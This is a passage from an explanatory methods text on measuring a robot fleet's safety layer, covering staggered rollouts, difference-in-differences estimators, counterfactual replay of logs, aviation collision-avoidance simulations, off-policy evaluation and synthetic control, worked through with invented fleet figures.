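Ratios are the wrong choice when a change adds the same number of incidents everywhere. If black ice adds 0.30 to the incident rate at both depots, the rates rise to 2.70 at depot A and 1.90 at the other. If depot A's new layer has no effect, comparing differences shows that correctly, but comparing ratios makes the layer appear to prevent 5% of incidents. Parallel trends can hold on both scales only if the depots start from the same rate or their rates would not have changed without the layer. The operator should choose the scale from earlier seasons' records, before seeing the results.

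The choice does not restrict how the operator reports the effect. *A Bayesian factor analysis model for non-randomised staggered designs* (2025) examines a rollout of peer workers who help regional health networks find people with hepatitis C. It reports the effect both as rate ratios and as the number of extra people found, with a separate figure for the first COVID-19 lockdown. A fleet operator could likewise estimate a ratio and convert it into incidents prevented under each policy version.

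### When the layer's effect changes over time

Economists usually analyse staggered rollouts with a two-way fixed-effects regression, which is the stepped-wedge model with a separate constant for every group and every period. The regression estimates a single effect for the whole rollout, and the estimate can even have the wrong sign if the true effect changes with time since installation.

Suppose the fleet stays on v1 for three months, all in the busy season. At each depot, the layer prevents 0.10 incidents per 1,000 hours in its first month, while engineers are still correcting its alarm thresholds, and 0.60 from the second month on.

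| Month | Depot A | Depot B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.90 (layer's first month) | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.40 (layer's second month) | 1.90 (layer's first month) |

The layer prevents incidents wherever it runs, yet the regression estimates its effect as +0.15, which would mean that it causes them. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved that the regression's estimate is a weighted average of all the two-group, two-period comparisons in the data. This example has two, with equal weight. The first, from month 1 to month 2, subtracts depot B's change of 0 from depot A's change of −0.10 and correctly gives −0.10. The second, from month 2 to month 3, subtracts depot A's change of −0.50 from depot B's change of −0.10 and gives +0.40, so the average is +0.15.

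The comparison that gives +0.40 uses depot A as a control although it already has the layer. Depot A improved because its layer got better, but the regression treats that improvement as what would have happened at depot B without the layer. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) describes the same fault in terms of negative weights. The regression's estimate is the layer's effect at A in month 2, plus half its effect at B in month 3, minus half its effect at A in month 3, so further improvement at depot A in month 3 makes the layer look worse. Randomizing which depot gets the layer first doesn't help, since swapping the depots gives the same +0.15.

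Comparisons that use already-treated states as controls make up a substantial part of some real estimates. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) decomposes a regression on minimum-wage increases in American states. These comparisons had about 20% of the weight and an average estimate of −0.006, while comparisons with untreated states had about 57% of the weight and an average of +0.006. The pooled estimate was therefore well below the average from the untreated controls, although the two sets of comparisons also cover different states and lengths of time.

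Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid the problem by estimating a separate effect for each group in each period, using only untreated groups as controls. For the groups that start in period *g*, the effect in period *t* is

$$\text{effect}(g,t)=\bigl(\bar Y_{g,t}-\bar Y_{g,g-1}\bigr)-\bigl(\bar Y_{w,t}-\bar Y_{w,g-1}\bigr)$$

where *w* stands for the groups still waiting in period *t*. Suppose the fleet has a third depot, C, that waits through all three months at 2.00. The formula then gives −0.10 and −0.60 for depot A and −0.10 for depot B, which are the true effects. A survey, *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), notes that another well-known estimator gives identical results for the first period after a group starts.

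Gardner, Thakral and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Stage Differences in Differences*, reach a similar result by regression. They estimate the group and period terms from untreated observations alone, subtract them from all the data, and compare what remains in the treated and untreated observations. Both methods need a group that is still waiting for the treatment, because once every group has it, there are no untreated observations for estimating the period terms (*Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation*, 2022). Without depot C, the operator could not estimate the layer's effect in its second month, when it starts to work properly.

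A rollout with many depots produces many separate effects. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods*, suggest averaging them by starting date or by time since the start, and give a formula for one overall figure. A fleet operator should also keep the policy versions separate. In the eight-week rollout, the layer's effect at depot A shrank from 0.60 to 0.12 between its first and second fortnight. Averaging by time since installation would make the layer appear to be wearing out. If a third depot were running v2 and still waiting for the layer in weeks 7–8, depot B's brand-new layer would also show an effect of 0.12, so the cause must be v2.

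Better controls don't guarantee parallel trends. Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their method to the minimum wage and teenage employment in the United States from 2001 to 2007. A two-way fixed-effects regression that allowed for regional trends showed no harm to employment, while their method showed a decrease. But when they tested whether states that later raised the wage had previously followed the same trend as the others, they found evidence against it. An operator can run the same test on the months before the rollout, although with a few dozen incidents per depot it would probably detect only large differences.

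### How fast to roll out

Xiong, Athey and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts*, worked out which schedule measures the effect most precisely. If incident rates change over time but groups don't differ, an operator should simply compare two equal halves of the fleet throughout. If groups differ but nothing changes over time, every group should switch at halftime, so that each serves as its own control. When groups differ and rates also change over time, the best share of groups with the treatment in period *t* of *T* is

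$$\frac{2t-1}{2T}$$

With 20 depots and five periods, 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 depots should have the layer in successive periods. The two depots still without it in the last period provide the controls that Callaway and Sant'Anna's method needs. If the depots fall into types, such as hilly and flat, each type should follow the same schedule.

Spreading out the starts matters more than the exact number of depots in each period. Under the same model, a stepped wedge with the layer at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 depots in successive periods would need about 7% more data than the best schedule for the same precision. If the operator instead ran a cautious pilot, with the layer at two depots from the second period and at the other 18 from the fifth, it would need nearly four times as much data as with the best schedule.

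Even the best schedule may give estimates too imprecise to detect a small effect. Suppose each of the 20 depots has 20 robots and each period lasts four weeks. Under v1 in busy-season conditions, the standard error would be about 0.23 incidents per 1,000 hours, small enough to detect an effect of 0.60. Under v2 in the quiet season, it would be about 0.17, which is larger than the effect of 0.10.

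Xiong and colleagues find that when an effect builds up slowly, the rollout should start slowly, speed up in the middle and slow down again at the end. Hussey and Hughes consider an intervention that reaches 50% of its effect in the first interval, 80% in the second and all of it in the third. The delay makes the effect harder to detect, and adding periods at the end of the trial recovers only part of the lost statistical power.

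The linear schedule assumes that the treatment's effect is constant. Xiong and colleagues argue that an effect that varies around an average can be treated as noise. That is reasonable if the effect varies haphazardly, but not if the layer improves steadily after installation, because the improvement then follows the rollout schedule. An operator can still use the linear schedule but should use only depots still waiting for the layer as controls in the analysis.

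### Effects that spread between depots

Interference is harder to spot in a rollout than in a holdout because it grows as more depots get the layer. Suppose again that delays in reaching remote operators add 0.10 incidents per 1,000 hours to every robot's rate when half the fleet has the layer, and 0.20 when all of it does. Under v2 in the quiet season, the rate at depots still waiting for the layer rises from 1.00 to 1.10 by the halfway point, while the rate at depots with the layer is 1.00. The layer appears to prevent 0.10 incidents per 1,000 hours in every period. The model's period terms include the general rise, as if the season had got worse, and the fleet's rate ends at 1.10, up from 1.00 before the rollout.

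*Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) splits the total effect on a group into a switching effect, from its own adoption, and a spillover effect, from adoption by others. In the invented fleet, these are −0.10 and +0.20, for a total of +0.10. To estimate the total, the operator needs depots that the rollout has not yet affected, even indirectly, such as ones with their own remote operators.

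The paper applies this to the rollout of Community Health Centers in the United States, comparing counties that received a centre with counties that had none and were more than 75 miles from the nearest exposure. The estimated total effect was a reduction in mortality in each of the first five periods. From the second period on, the confidence intervals excluded zero. A robot company with all its depots in one city may have no depots far enough away to serve as controls.

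### Rollouts that do not go to plan

Operators often have good reasons not to randomise the order, such as protecting the most dangerous depots first or starting with the easiest ones in case the layer causes problems. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between depots, but not a temporary difference that led the operator to choose a depot. Suppose the operator picks depot A because it had 50 incidents in two weeks when its usual number is 40. It would probably fall back to about 40 without any layer, and the estimate would wrongly include that drop, 0.50 incidents per 1,000 hours, as an effect of the layer. This is regression to the mean, and the resulting bias can be reduced by taking the baseline from months before the ones used to choose the depots.

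Choosing the order deliberately also makes early results a less reliable guide to later depots. Callaway and Sant'Anna discuss cases in which those who benefit most adopt first. If the layer prevents 30% of incidents everywhere, it prevents 0.72 incidents per 1,000 hours at a depot with a rate of 2.40 and 0.48 at one with a rate of 1.60. The operator can still protect the dangerous depots early by sorting depots into risk classes and drawing lots within each class. *Model-assisted inference for dynamic causal effects in staggered rollout cluster randomized experiments* (2025) analyses randomised rollouts by comparing groups with different assigned starting dates within the same period, and an operator could do this separately for each class.

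Software can also reach the whole fleet too quickly for its effect to be measured. Waymo, for instance, took only 12 days to roll out a fix for its cars' behaviour around school buses. If the invented fleet added the layer at an even pace over 12 days, under v2 in the quiet season, the operator would expect about 17 incidents in the hours without the layer and 15 in the hours with it. Those counts would be nearly useless for judging the layer. That speed is still right for an urgent fix, but evidence of the fix's effect has to come from elsewhere.

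Halting a rollout after a bad start creates a subtler error. Suppose depot A gets a layer that has no effect, under v1 in the busy season, and the operator stops the rollout if A has more incidents than B in the first two weeks. Nearly half of such rollouts would stop by chance alone, and in those the layer would appear to have caused about seven incidents. *Group sequential designs for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* covers trials whose interim checks are planned in advance so that the analysis can allow for them. After a halt, if depot A keeps the layer safely while B continues to wait, the operator has a parallel trial and can collect more data before deciding.

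A rollback removes the layer from depots that already had it, which violates the assumption in Callaway and Sant'Anna's standard method that a treated group stays treated. They consider other patterns hard to analyse without further restrictions on how effects vary. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) extends the approach to treatments that can fall below their starting level. Xiong and colleagues point out that a group may not return to its original state when the treatment stops. Pedestrians who have learned that robots always stop may keep stepping out in front of them, so the rate after a rollback could be higher than before the layer was added. If the operator rolls back the policy in the same release, the rollback again mixes the effects of the layer and the policy.

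### Driver assistance in Texas and robots in warehouses

Carmakers introduced advanced driver assistance in a very large staggered rollout that they did not design as an experiment. About 10% of car models offered it in at least one version in model year 2010, and 53% did by 2018. The systems include automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane departure warnings. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) studied all registered cars and all accidents in Texas over nine years, using data on which versions of each model had the systems. It found that the systems reduced a motorist's risk of any accident by 11 to 14% and the risk of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third.

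This is better evidence than a test track can give, because it includes ordinary drivers and any habits they develop around the systems. But nobody randomised who got the systems, and people who pay for a better-equipped version may drive more carefully or cover more miles on motorways. The figures are also for the whole set of features, so they don't isolate the effect of automatic braking. The reduction in all accidents is only slightly larger than the 10% that the invented layer achieves under v2, and the study used nine years of data from an entire state to detect it.

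The U.S. Department of Transportation notes that vehicles with and without a safety system grow less alike as the system becomes standard, which makes them harder to compare. It recommends that analysts account for the ageing of vehicle models. A robot fleet has the same problem if the last depots without the safety layer also have the oldest robots.

The timing of a rollout also affects which harms it can reveal. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries to workers than those without, but 77% more minor ones. These are only associations, because the robots were not assigned to warehouses at random. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), the increase in minor injuries was especially sharp at busy times such as Amazon's Prime Day and the winter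 holidays. A company that finished its rollout between those peaks, or counted only severe injuries, would have missed much of the harm.

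## Replaying logged events with and without the layer

Once every depot has the layer, the operator can still compare results with it on and off through counterfactual replay, which re-runs the robots' logs in simulation. Nobody has to go without protection, and the operator can use one recording to test every combination of policy and layer. Only one of those combinations was running on the street, though, so results for the others depend on assumptions about how people and vehicles would have reacted.

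### Four runs of the same scene

Engineers first rebuild the scene from the robot's logs, including the map, the robot's position and speed, its sensor data and the paths of everyone nearby. They run v1 without the layer and check that the simulation reproduces what happened. Then they run v1 with the layer, v2 without it and v2 with it, all from the same starting point.

The first run repeats what the robot already did on the street, but it is needed because simulators fail to reproduce some incidents. Suppose v1 alone hits something in only 34 of 40 reconstructed incidents. Comparing the log with simulated runs that include the layer would then count the other six as collisions the layer prevented. Engineers avoid this error by comparing simulated runs only with other simulated runs.

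It is easier to return software to an earlier state than a street scene. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, 2026) train AI agents that repair computer programs. They return an agent to a saved state, try a different action and let the agent continue from there. They use only tasks that passed a consistency check over three reruns. No reconstruction of a street scene can be that exact, because a robot's log contains a pedestrian's position but not what she was paying attention to.

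Suppose the operator of the invented fleet replays a busy-season week in which v1 ran without the layer and had 40 incidents. With the layer, 16 of them no longer occur. The operator also replays the week's ordinary operation, where the layer causes four new incidents, for example by stopping a robot in front of a cyclist. The number of incidents with the layer, divided by the number without it, is

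$$\frac{24+4}{40}=0.70$$

which matches the true rates of 1.40 and 2.00. Replaying only the 40 incidents would give 24/40 = 0.60, because the layer can't cause a new incident in a scene that already had one. The mistake is easy to make, since incident recordings are the ones engineers most want to study.

Ordinary operation comes to nearly 20,000 hours a week. A small sample of those hours is not enough, because a random 5% would miss all four new incidents about 80% of the time. The run with the layer is identical to the run without it until the layer acts, so the operator needs to simulate only the moments when the layer would have acted. Shadow mode can be used to find them.

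### How each method errs after the robot leaves its path

In shadow mode the layer cannot act, so only its first decision in each event is sure to be realistic. After that, the robot continues along a path that the layer would have changed. For example, if the layer would have stopped the robot before a driveway, the robot would never have reached the middle of the driveway, where the layer raises more alarms. Counting every alarm would therefore overstate how often the layer would act.

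Shadow mode puts an upper limit on the layer's possible benefit, though it can't show how an intervention would have ended. If the layer would have acted before only 22 of the 40 incidents, it could have prevented at most 22, apart from indirect effects such as a robot reaching a crossing later because of an earlier stop. Shadow mode puts no similarly useful limit on the harm, since any of the layer's stops might have caused a new incident. Good alarms also don't guarantee fewer incidents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed research on AI systems that write software and found that improving one part of a system often fails to improve the final result.

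Open-loop replay moves the robot along its new path while everyone else repeats their recorded motion. This is reasonable for a moment, but then it produces false collisions. Suppose engineers replay an old recording with the layer added, and the robot stops suddenly. The cyclist behind it keeps riding and hits it, although a real cyclist might have braked. Anyone relying on the replay would blame the layer for a collision it might not have caused.

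Removing the layer can produce the opposite error. Suppose a pedestrian stepped in front of a robot because the layer had stopped the robot. In a replay without the layer, the simulated robot keeps moving and hits her, although she would probably have waited if she had seen it moving. The layer then gets credit for preventing an incident that probably would not have happened. Open-loop replay therefore tends to make a proposed layer look worse than it is and an installed layer look better.

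In closed-loop simulation, the other road users react to the robot according to a model of their behaviour. This removes many false collisions but can also remove real ones. Suppose a cyclist must react within 1.2 seconds to avoid a robot that stops, and nine cyclists in ten would manage it. If every simulated cyclist has the same typical reaction time, 100 such stops produce no collisions in simulation, though they would produce about ten with real cyclists. A simulator that draws a different reaction time for each run would get close to ten if the spread of times matches that of real cyclists.

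Engineers can also train a neural network on driving logs to predict how others will move. But if robots without the layer rarely stopped abruptly, those logs contain few examples of how people react when one does. The model would then be least reliable at predicting reactions to abrupt stops, which matter most for judging the layer.

### Counting prevented and induced collisions in aviation

Aircraft engineers have the most experience with this kind of comparison. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is mandatory on large airliners, tracks nearby aircraft by radio and issues an instruction to climb or descend if it predicts a collision. Its successor, ACAS X, selects instructions using a table of penalties that engineers compute in advance. Collisions are too rare to compare the two systems by counting them. Airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650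 million flight hours, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025).

Engineers therefore count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. They draw encounters from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when close together, and simulate each one with and without the system. Researchers built the models used for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Engineers can draw dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real life, as long as they give each one less weight in the total.

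The result is a risk ratio. With *w* for the weight of each encounter and *P* for the probability that it becomes a near collision,

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,P_i(\text{with system})}{\sum_i w_i\,P_i(\text{without system})}$$

*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives the international targets for systems equivalent to TCAS. The ratio must be no higher than 0.18 when the other aircraft has no such system and 0.04 when it has one. The simulations that Katz and colleagues review suggest that TCAS reduces the risk by factors of about 8 and 62 in those two cases, or ratios of 0.125 and 0.016. The result for the second case assumes that both crews follow the advice.

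Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, simulated pilots who avoid each other by sight, and divided the risk ratio into two parts. The unresolved part counts near collisions that happen with or without the avoidance manoeuvres, and the induced part counts those the manoeuvres cause. For the invented layer under v1, the two parts are 24/40 = 0.60 and 4/40 = 0.10, which add up to 0.70. Another layer could reach the same total without inducing any incidents, and it would be easier to defend, because the people in induced incidents would have been safe if the operator hadn't added the layer. Underhill and colleagues expect a few induced near collisions in any system but treat a large number as a possible sign of a hazard in the logic.

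The simulated pilots were too good, partly because they knew the other aircraft's exact position and speed. This was acceptable for checking a drone safety standard against the performance of human pilots, because overstating the pilots' skill made the comparison harder for the drones. For a robot operator, the same kind of error could make the layer look either worse or better than it is. Simulated pedestrians who dodge too well prevent incidents in the runs without the layer, which hides some of its benefit, and in the runs with it, which hides some of its harm.

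The result also depends on the choice of encounters. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS, depending on the set of encounters. A set can also leave out whole types of event. Earlier studies with encounter models had not examined how TCAS handles several threatening aircraft at once, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) found in archived radar data that such encounters were more frequent than expected.

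### Pilots who did not follow the advice

TCAS calculates its advice on the assumption that a pilot told to climb will start within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) compared this assumption with eight months of recordings from the Boston area. Only 13% of the responses met it. In 63% of cases the pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they moved in the opposite direction, in some cases probably because they could see the other aircraft. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) warns that simulations can underestimate the risk if they use the same model of pilot response for every encounter.

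This problem contributed to a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, which killed 71 people. An air traffic controller told a Russian crew to descend just as TCAS issued them an advisory to climb, and they followed the controller. The crew of the other aircraft, a DHL cargo jet, followed TCAS and also descended. TCAS could have reversed both advisories, but it kept predicting the Russian aircraft's path as if the crew were climbing, so the existing advisories appeared adequate until the last few seconds.

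Kuchar and Drumm examined what other versions of the system would have done. Only one aircraft in each pair has the authority to start a reversal, and in this case it was the Russian one. If the DHL aircraft had had that authority, the two would probably still have collided, because the rules also required a vertical gap of at least 100 feet before a reversal. A proposed change to the rules would have produced a reversal whichever aircraft had the authority.

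That last finding is fairly secure because it concerns what a known program would calculate from recorded positions. Whether the reversal would have saved the aircraft also depends on the crews. Kuchar and Drumm assume both would have obeyed, which is plausible since the Russian crew was already descending and the DHL crew had followed its earlier advice. A later version of TCAS changed the reversal rules, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) tested that version on generated encounters.

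A robot's motors carry out its safety layer's commands much more reliably than pilots follow TCAS instructions. The people around the robot are less predictable, so the replay needs the same kind of field data about them. For example, a remote operator who overrides needless stops may sometimes override a necessary one.

### Waymo's simulated collisions

In 2019, Waymo's cars in Phoenix did most of their driving with a trained operator behind the wheel. The operators sometimes took control to avoid a possible collision, so they acted as a human safety layer. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) simulated what the cars would have done if the operators had not intervened.

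Waymo first simulated the car's software from the moment of the takeover while the other road users repeated their recorded motion. If the car's simulated path overlapped with another road user's, Waymo ran a second simulation in which that road user could brake or swerve. It had calibrated its models of human reactions with data from real collisions and near-collisions. The simulations covered only a few seconds after each takeover, because human behaviour is harder to predict over longer periods.

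More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, in addition to 18 actual ones, over 6.1 million miles. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. An airbag deployed or would have deployed in eight contacts, five of them simulated, so counting only the actual contacts would have missed most of the more serious events. If the 18 actual contacts would also have happened without the operators, the operators' risk ratio was 18/47, or roughly 0.4.

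The two-stage method would miss a driver who swerved around a slowing Waymo car and hit something else, because other road users could react only if the first simulation showed an overlap. For simplicity, Schwall and colleagues also had the models give a single response to each situation. They describe the results as informative but not definitive. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo likewise considers neither simulation nor real driving sufficient by itself.

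The operator of the invented fleet could use the same approach to estimate the incident rate for v2 without the layer, which is missing from the record. Suppose that in a quiet-season week, with v2 and the layer, the layer intervenes 500 times and the robots have 18 incidents. When the operator replays these events without the layer, four of the interventions end in incidents and two of the 18 incidents don't happen. So v2 alone would have had 18 + 4 − 2 = 20 incidents, or 1.00 per 1,000 hours.

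Because most interventions turn out to be unnecessary, even a small simulation error rate could greatly inflate the estimated benefit. Suppose the simulator produces a false incident in 1% of the other 496 interventions. That adds about five incidents, so v2 alone would appear to have 25 a week and the layer would appear to prevent 28% of them, when it actually prevents 10%.

### Scenes selected by the old policy

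When engineers replay v1's logs with v2, they test v2 in the situations that v1 got into. Suppose the logs cover five busy-season weeks, in which v1 had 200 incidents without the layer. A complete and accurate replay of all the hours would give these results:

| Policy | Incidents without layer | Prevented by layer | Caused by layer | Incidents with layer | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 140 | 0.70 |
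| v2 | 120 | 24 | 12 | 108 | 0.90 |

Suppose 80 of v2's 120 incidents occur in scenes where v1 also had one, and the other 40 in scenes that v1 passed through safely. If engineers replay only v1's incidents, v2 alone will appear to remove 60% of incidents, although it removes 40%. The replay can also exaggerate the layer's effect under v2. If the layer prevents 20 of the 80 incidents and four of the other 40, the measured risk ratio will be 60/80 = 0.75 instead of the true 0.90.

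Replaying every hour of the log corrects those errors but still starts each scene where v1 had taken the robot. If v2 drives closer to the kerb, it will meet reversing cars more often than v1 did, and few of v1's recordings start that close to it. Engineers could let v2 drive whole trips in simulation and choose its own positions, but the simulator would then have to generate more of the surroundings. A better check is to record v2's first weeks on the street, find which situations have become more common, and replay those with the layer on and off.

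Using logged events in development creates another kind of selection. Schwall and colleagues used the software that each car was running at the time of the takeover. They explain that results from their newest software could have been misleading, because Waymo had already used the 2019 takeovers to improve it. Similarly, if engineers built v2 partly by correcting v1's logged incidents, v2 will do better in those scenes than in new ones, and the layer will have fewer incidents to prevent there. The operator can keep some recordings out of development and training and use only those for the comparison.

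### Random seeds and paired runs

Many learned policies use random numbers to choose their movements, so two runs of the same scene can end differently. Engineers can make runs repeatable with a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random numbers. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one robot policy on four simulated household tasks, such as washing lettuce. Each pair of runs had the same starting scene and seed but differed in one condition, such as the lighting or the camera angle. Without a fixed seed, the policy's actions were not repeatable.

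Turning the external cameras by up to 2 degrees changed the outcome in 8 of the 80 pairs, but the success rate stayed the same because four successes became failures and four failures became successes. The strongest image blur turned 59 successes into failures and no failures into successes.

With the new camera angle, four episodes went from success to failure and four went from failure to success. Some of these eight changes may be due to chance, even with a shared seed. A slightly different image can change an early movement, and from then on the same random numbers apply to different situations.

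The same thing can happen when engineers replay a scene with the layer on and off. Suppose a scene has a 10% chance of an incident with or without the layer. If chance affects the two runs independently, they will differ 18% of the time, and the layer will appear to have prevented an incident in half of those cases and caused one in the other half. The net effect would be correct on average, but engineers could waste weeks looking for the fault behind incidents that the layer did not cause. Running each scene with many seeds and comparing the incident probabilities avoids this. The operator can't take the frequency of changed outcomes from RoboCasa-Shift, though, because Wang and colleagues tested only one policy, and only in simulation.

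### Estimating the effect from the log without a simulator

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform from a log that another policy produced. It works when the old policy sometimes did, by chance, what the new one would do more often. Suppose v1 slows down in 20% of its approaches to a certain type of driveway and keeps its speed in the rest. In 10,000 logged approaches, it had 4 incidents in the 2,000 slow ones and 80 in the 8,000 fast ones. The operator wants to know how many incidents to expect with a layer that made 90% of approaches slow.

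Importance weighting multiplies each logged outcome by the probability of its action under the new arrangement divided by its probability under the old one. The weight is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for slow approaches and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for fast ones. The estimate is 4 × 4.5 + 80 × 0.125 = 28 incidents, compared with the 84 that occurred. If v1 slows more often when a car is coming, the weights must use v1's probabilities in each scene.

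The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about nine, because most of it comes from only four incidents. Estimates for sequences of actions are even less precise, because the weights multiply. If the layer doubles the probability of each of ten successive actions, a single logged run gets a weight of 1,024 and can dominate the result.

A doubly robust estimate adds a prediction model, much as Quintas-Martinez and colleagues do when they attribute a change to its causes:

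$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\hat g(x_i)+w_i\bigl(Y_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here *q̂* is the predicted probability of an incident after action *a* in scene *x*, and *ĝ* is the average of those predictions over the actions the robot would take with the layer. *Y* is the actual outcome and *w* is the importance weight. The second term uses the logged outcomes to correct the predictions. As before, the predictions or the weights can be wrong, but not both, and the log must contain every kind of action the robot would take with the layer.

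That condition often fails for a safety layer. If v1 never braked hard in the middle of a crossing, the old probability of doing so is zero, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. The doubly robust formula still gives a number, but the log has no such stops to correct the model's predictions, and collecting more data from v1 would not add any. The estimate of their effect is therefore only the model's uncorrected prediction.

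Li and colleagues skip decisions where their software agent almost always takes the same action. An operator evaluating a safety layer can't skip those decisions, because the layer exists to take actions the policy would not. Off-policy evaluation is therefore better suited to adjustments of familiar behaviour, such as slowing down a little earlier, than to emergency stops. To evaluate emergency stops, the operator needs a simulator or a field trial that includes them.

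### Correcting the simulator with real outcomes

Katz and colleagues report that engineers flew 279 scripted encounters while developing the airliner version of ACAS X and used the data to update and validate their simulations. The engineers chose encounters in which the aircraft could always stay safely apart, so the flights tested the simulator's models but didn't directly measure collision risk. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary flights then revealed further problems with the alerts and the tracking of other aircraft. Waymo similarly uses a closed test course to check its simulator's assumptions about the car.

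An operator can also use a small sample of real outcomes to correct a large number of simulated ones. With *s* for the simulated outcome of an event and *y* for the real one, the corrected incident probability is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-s_j)$$

The first term is the average over all *N* simulated events. The second is the simulator's average error on the *n* events with known real outcomes.

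Suppose the operator replays 10,000 interventions at walking pace with the layer removed, and the simulator predicts 90 incidents. In a randomised field check, the software withholds 1,000 other interventions of the same kind. The simulator predicts nine incidents among those, and eight happen. That is one too many per 1,000 interventions, or 10 per 10,000, so the corrected estimate for the replayed interventions is 90 − 10 = 80.

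The precision of the corrected estimate depends on whether the simulator predicts incidents in the scenes where they really occurred. Using only the eight real incidents, the operator would estimate 80 with a standard error of about 28. If seven of the nine predicted incidents match real ones, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 17. If none match, the standard error is about 41, and the operator would do better to ignore the simulator. The simulated and real totals are nine and eight in both cases, so close agreement between totals is weak evidence that a simulator is good.

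The real sample must also include runs without the layer, because a simulator could reproduce every logged run with the layer and still be wrong about what would happen without it. A field check at walking pace provides such runs only for slow robots. The correction may not hold for a fast robot on a crossing, where nobody would withhold the layer to check.

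## Before-and-after comparisons of deployed vehicles

Often nobody plans an experiment. The operator gives the layer to every robot on the same day, keeps no holdout, and later has only the incident record from before and after. The simplest estimate is the rate ratio:

$$\text{rate ratio}=\frac{\text{incidents}_{\text{after}}/\text{exposure}_{\text{after}}}{\text{incidents}_{\text{before}}/\text{exposure}_{\text{before}}}$$

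The invented fleet had 40 incidents in the last week before the change and 18 in the first week after it, over the same number of hours. The ratio of the two rates is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.79, so the incident rate almost certainly fell. But the ratio combines the effects of the safety layer, v2 and the quiet season.

### Continuing the old trend

An interrupted time series uses many periods before the change to estimate where the rate was heading, and compares the later periods with a continuation of that trend. A common model is

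$$\log\frac{\mathrm{E}[\text{incidents}_t]}{\text{exposure}_t}=a+bt+cD_t+d\,D_t(t-t_0)$$

where *D* is 0 before the layer starts at time *t*₀ and 1 afterwards. The old trend is *b*, the immediate jump is *c*, and *d* is the change in the trend.

Suppose the remote operators are improving, which lowers the fleet's incident rate by 1% a week. Then the company adds a safety layer that has no effect. The average rate in the 12 weeks after the change will be 11% lower than in the 12 weeks before it, so someone who compared only the two averages would conclude that the layer prevented 11% of incidents. In the time-series model, that fall is part of the existing trend, and the estimated jump is zero apart from chance.

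Fitting a separate trend on each side of the layer's launch roughly doubles the standard error of the jump, so the operator needs about four times as many weeks of data for the same precision. A line fitted to the busy season can't predict the quiet one. To estimate a seasonal pattern, the operator needs records from several years on the same streets, which few robot fleets have. If v2 is deployed on the same day as the layer, the jump includes the effects of both.

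### Comparison groups and synthetic control

Vehicles or places without the layer can show the general trend directly. In 2014 Transport for London announced that deaths and serious injuries had fallen by an average of 58% where safety cameras operated. However, TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards in casualty* reports that they had fallen by the same percentage across all of London.

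Subtracting the comparison group's change gives a difference-in-differences estimate, which assumes parallel trends. If no single group followed the same path as the treated one, analysts can combine several. A synthetic control is a weighted average of untreated groups, with weights chosen to reproduce the treated group's record before the change. With *Y*₁ for the treated group's rate and *Yⱼ* for the others, the effect at time *t* is

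$$\text{effect}_t=Y_{1t}-\sum_j w_jY_{jt},\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1$$

Suppose an operator works in three cities, installs the layer only in city A, and releases a new policy in all three before the second busy season. The incident rates per 1,000 hours are:

| Period | City A | City B | City C | Half B, half C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First busy season | 1.80 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Quiet season | 1.45 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 1.45 |
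| Second busy season | 1.05 (layer) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

City A's incident rate fell by 42% from one busy season to the next. The average rate of cities B and C matched City A's in both earlier seasons and was 1.50 in the second busy season, so the layer prevented about 30% of the incidents expected without it. This comparison works only because cities B and C also received the new policy.

To judge whether the gap could be chance, the analyst repeats the calculation as if each of the other cities in turn had received the layer instead. If the layer did nothing and all the cities were comparable, city A would have the largest gap one time in 20 with 20 cities, and one time in three with three. When incidents are rare, the analyst may choose weights that fit chance variation in the old record and then predict the later rates badly.

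### A layer installed after a bad month

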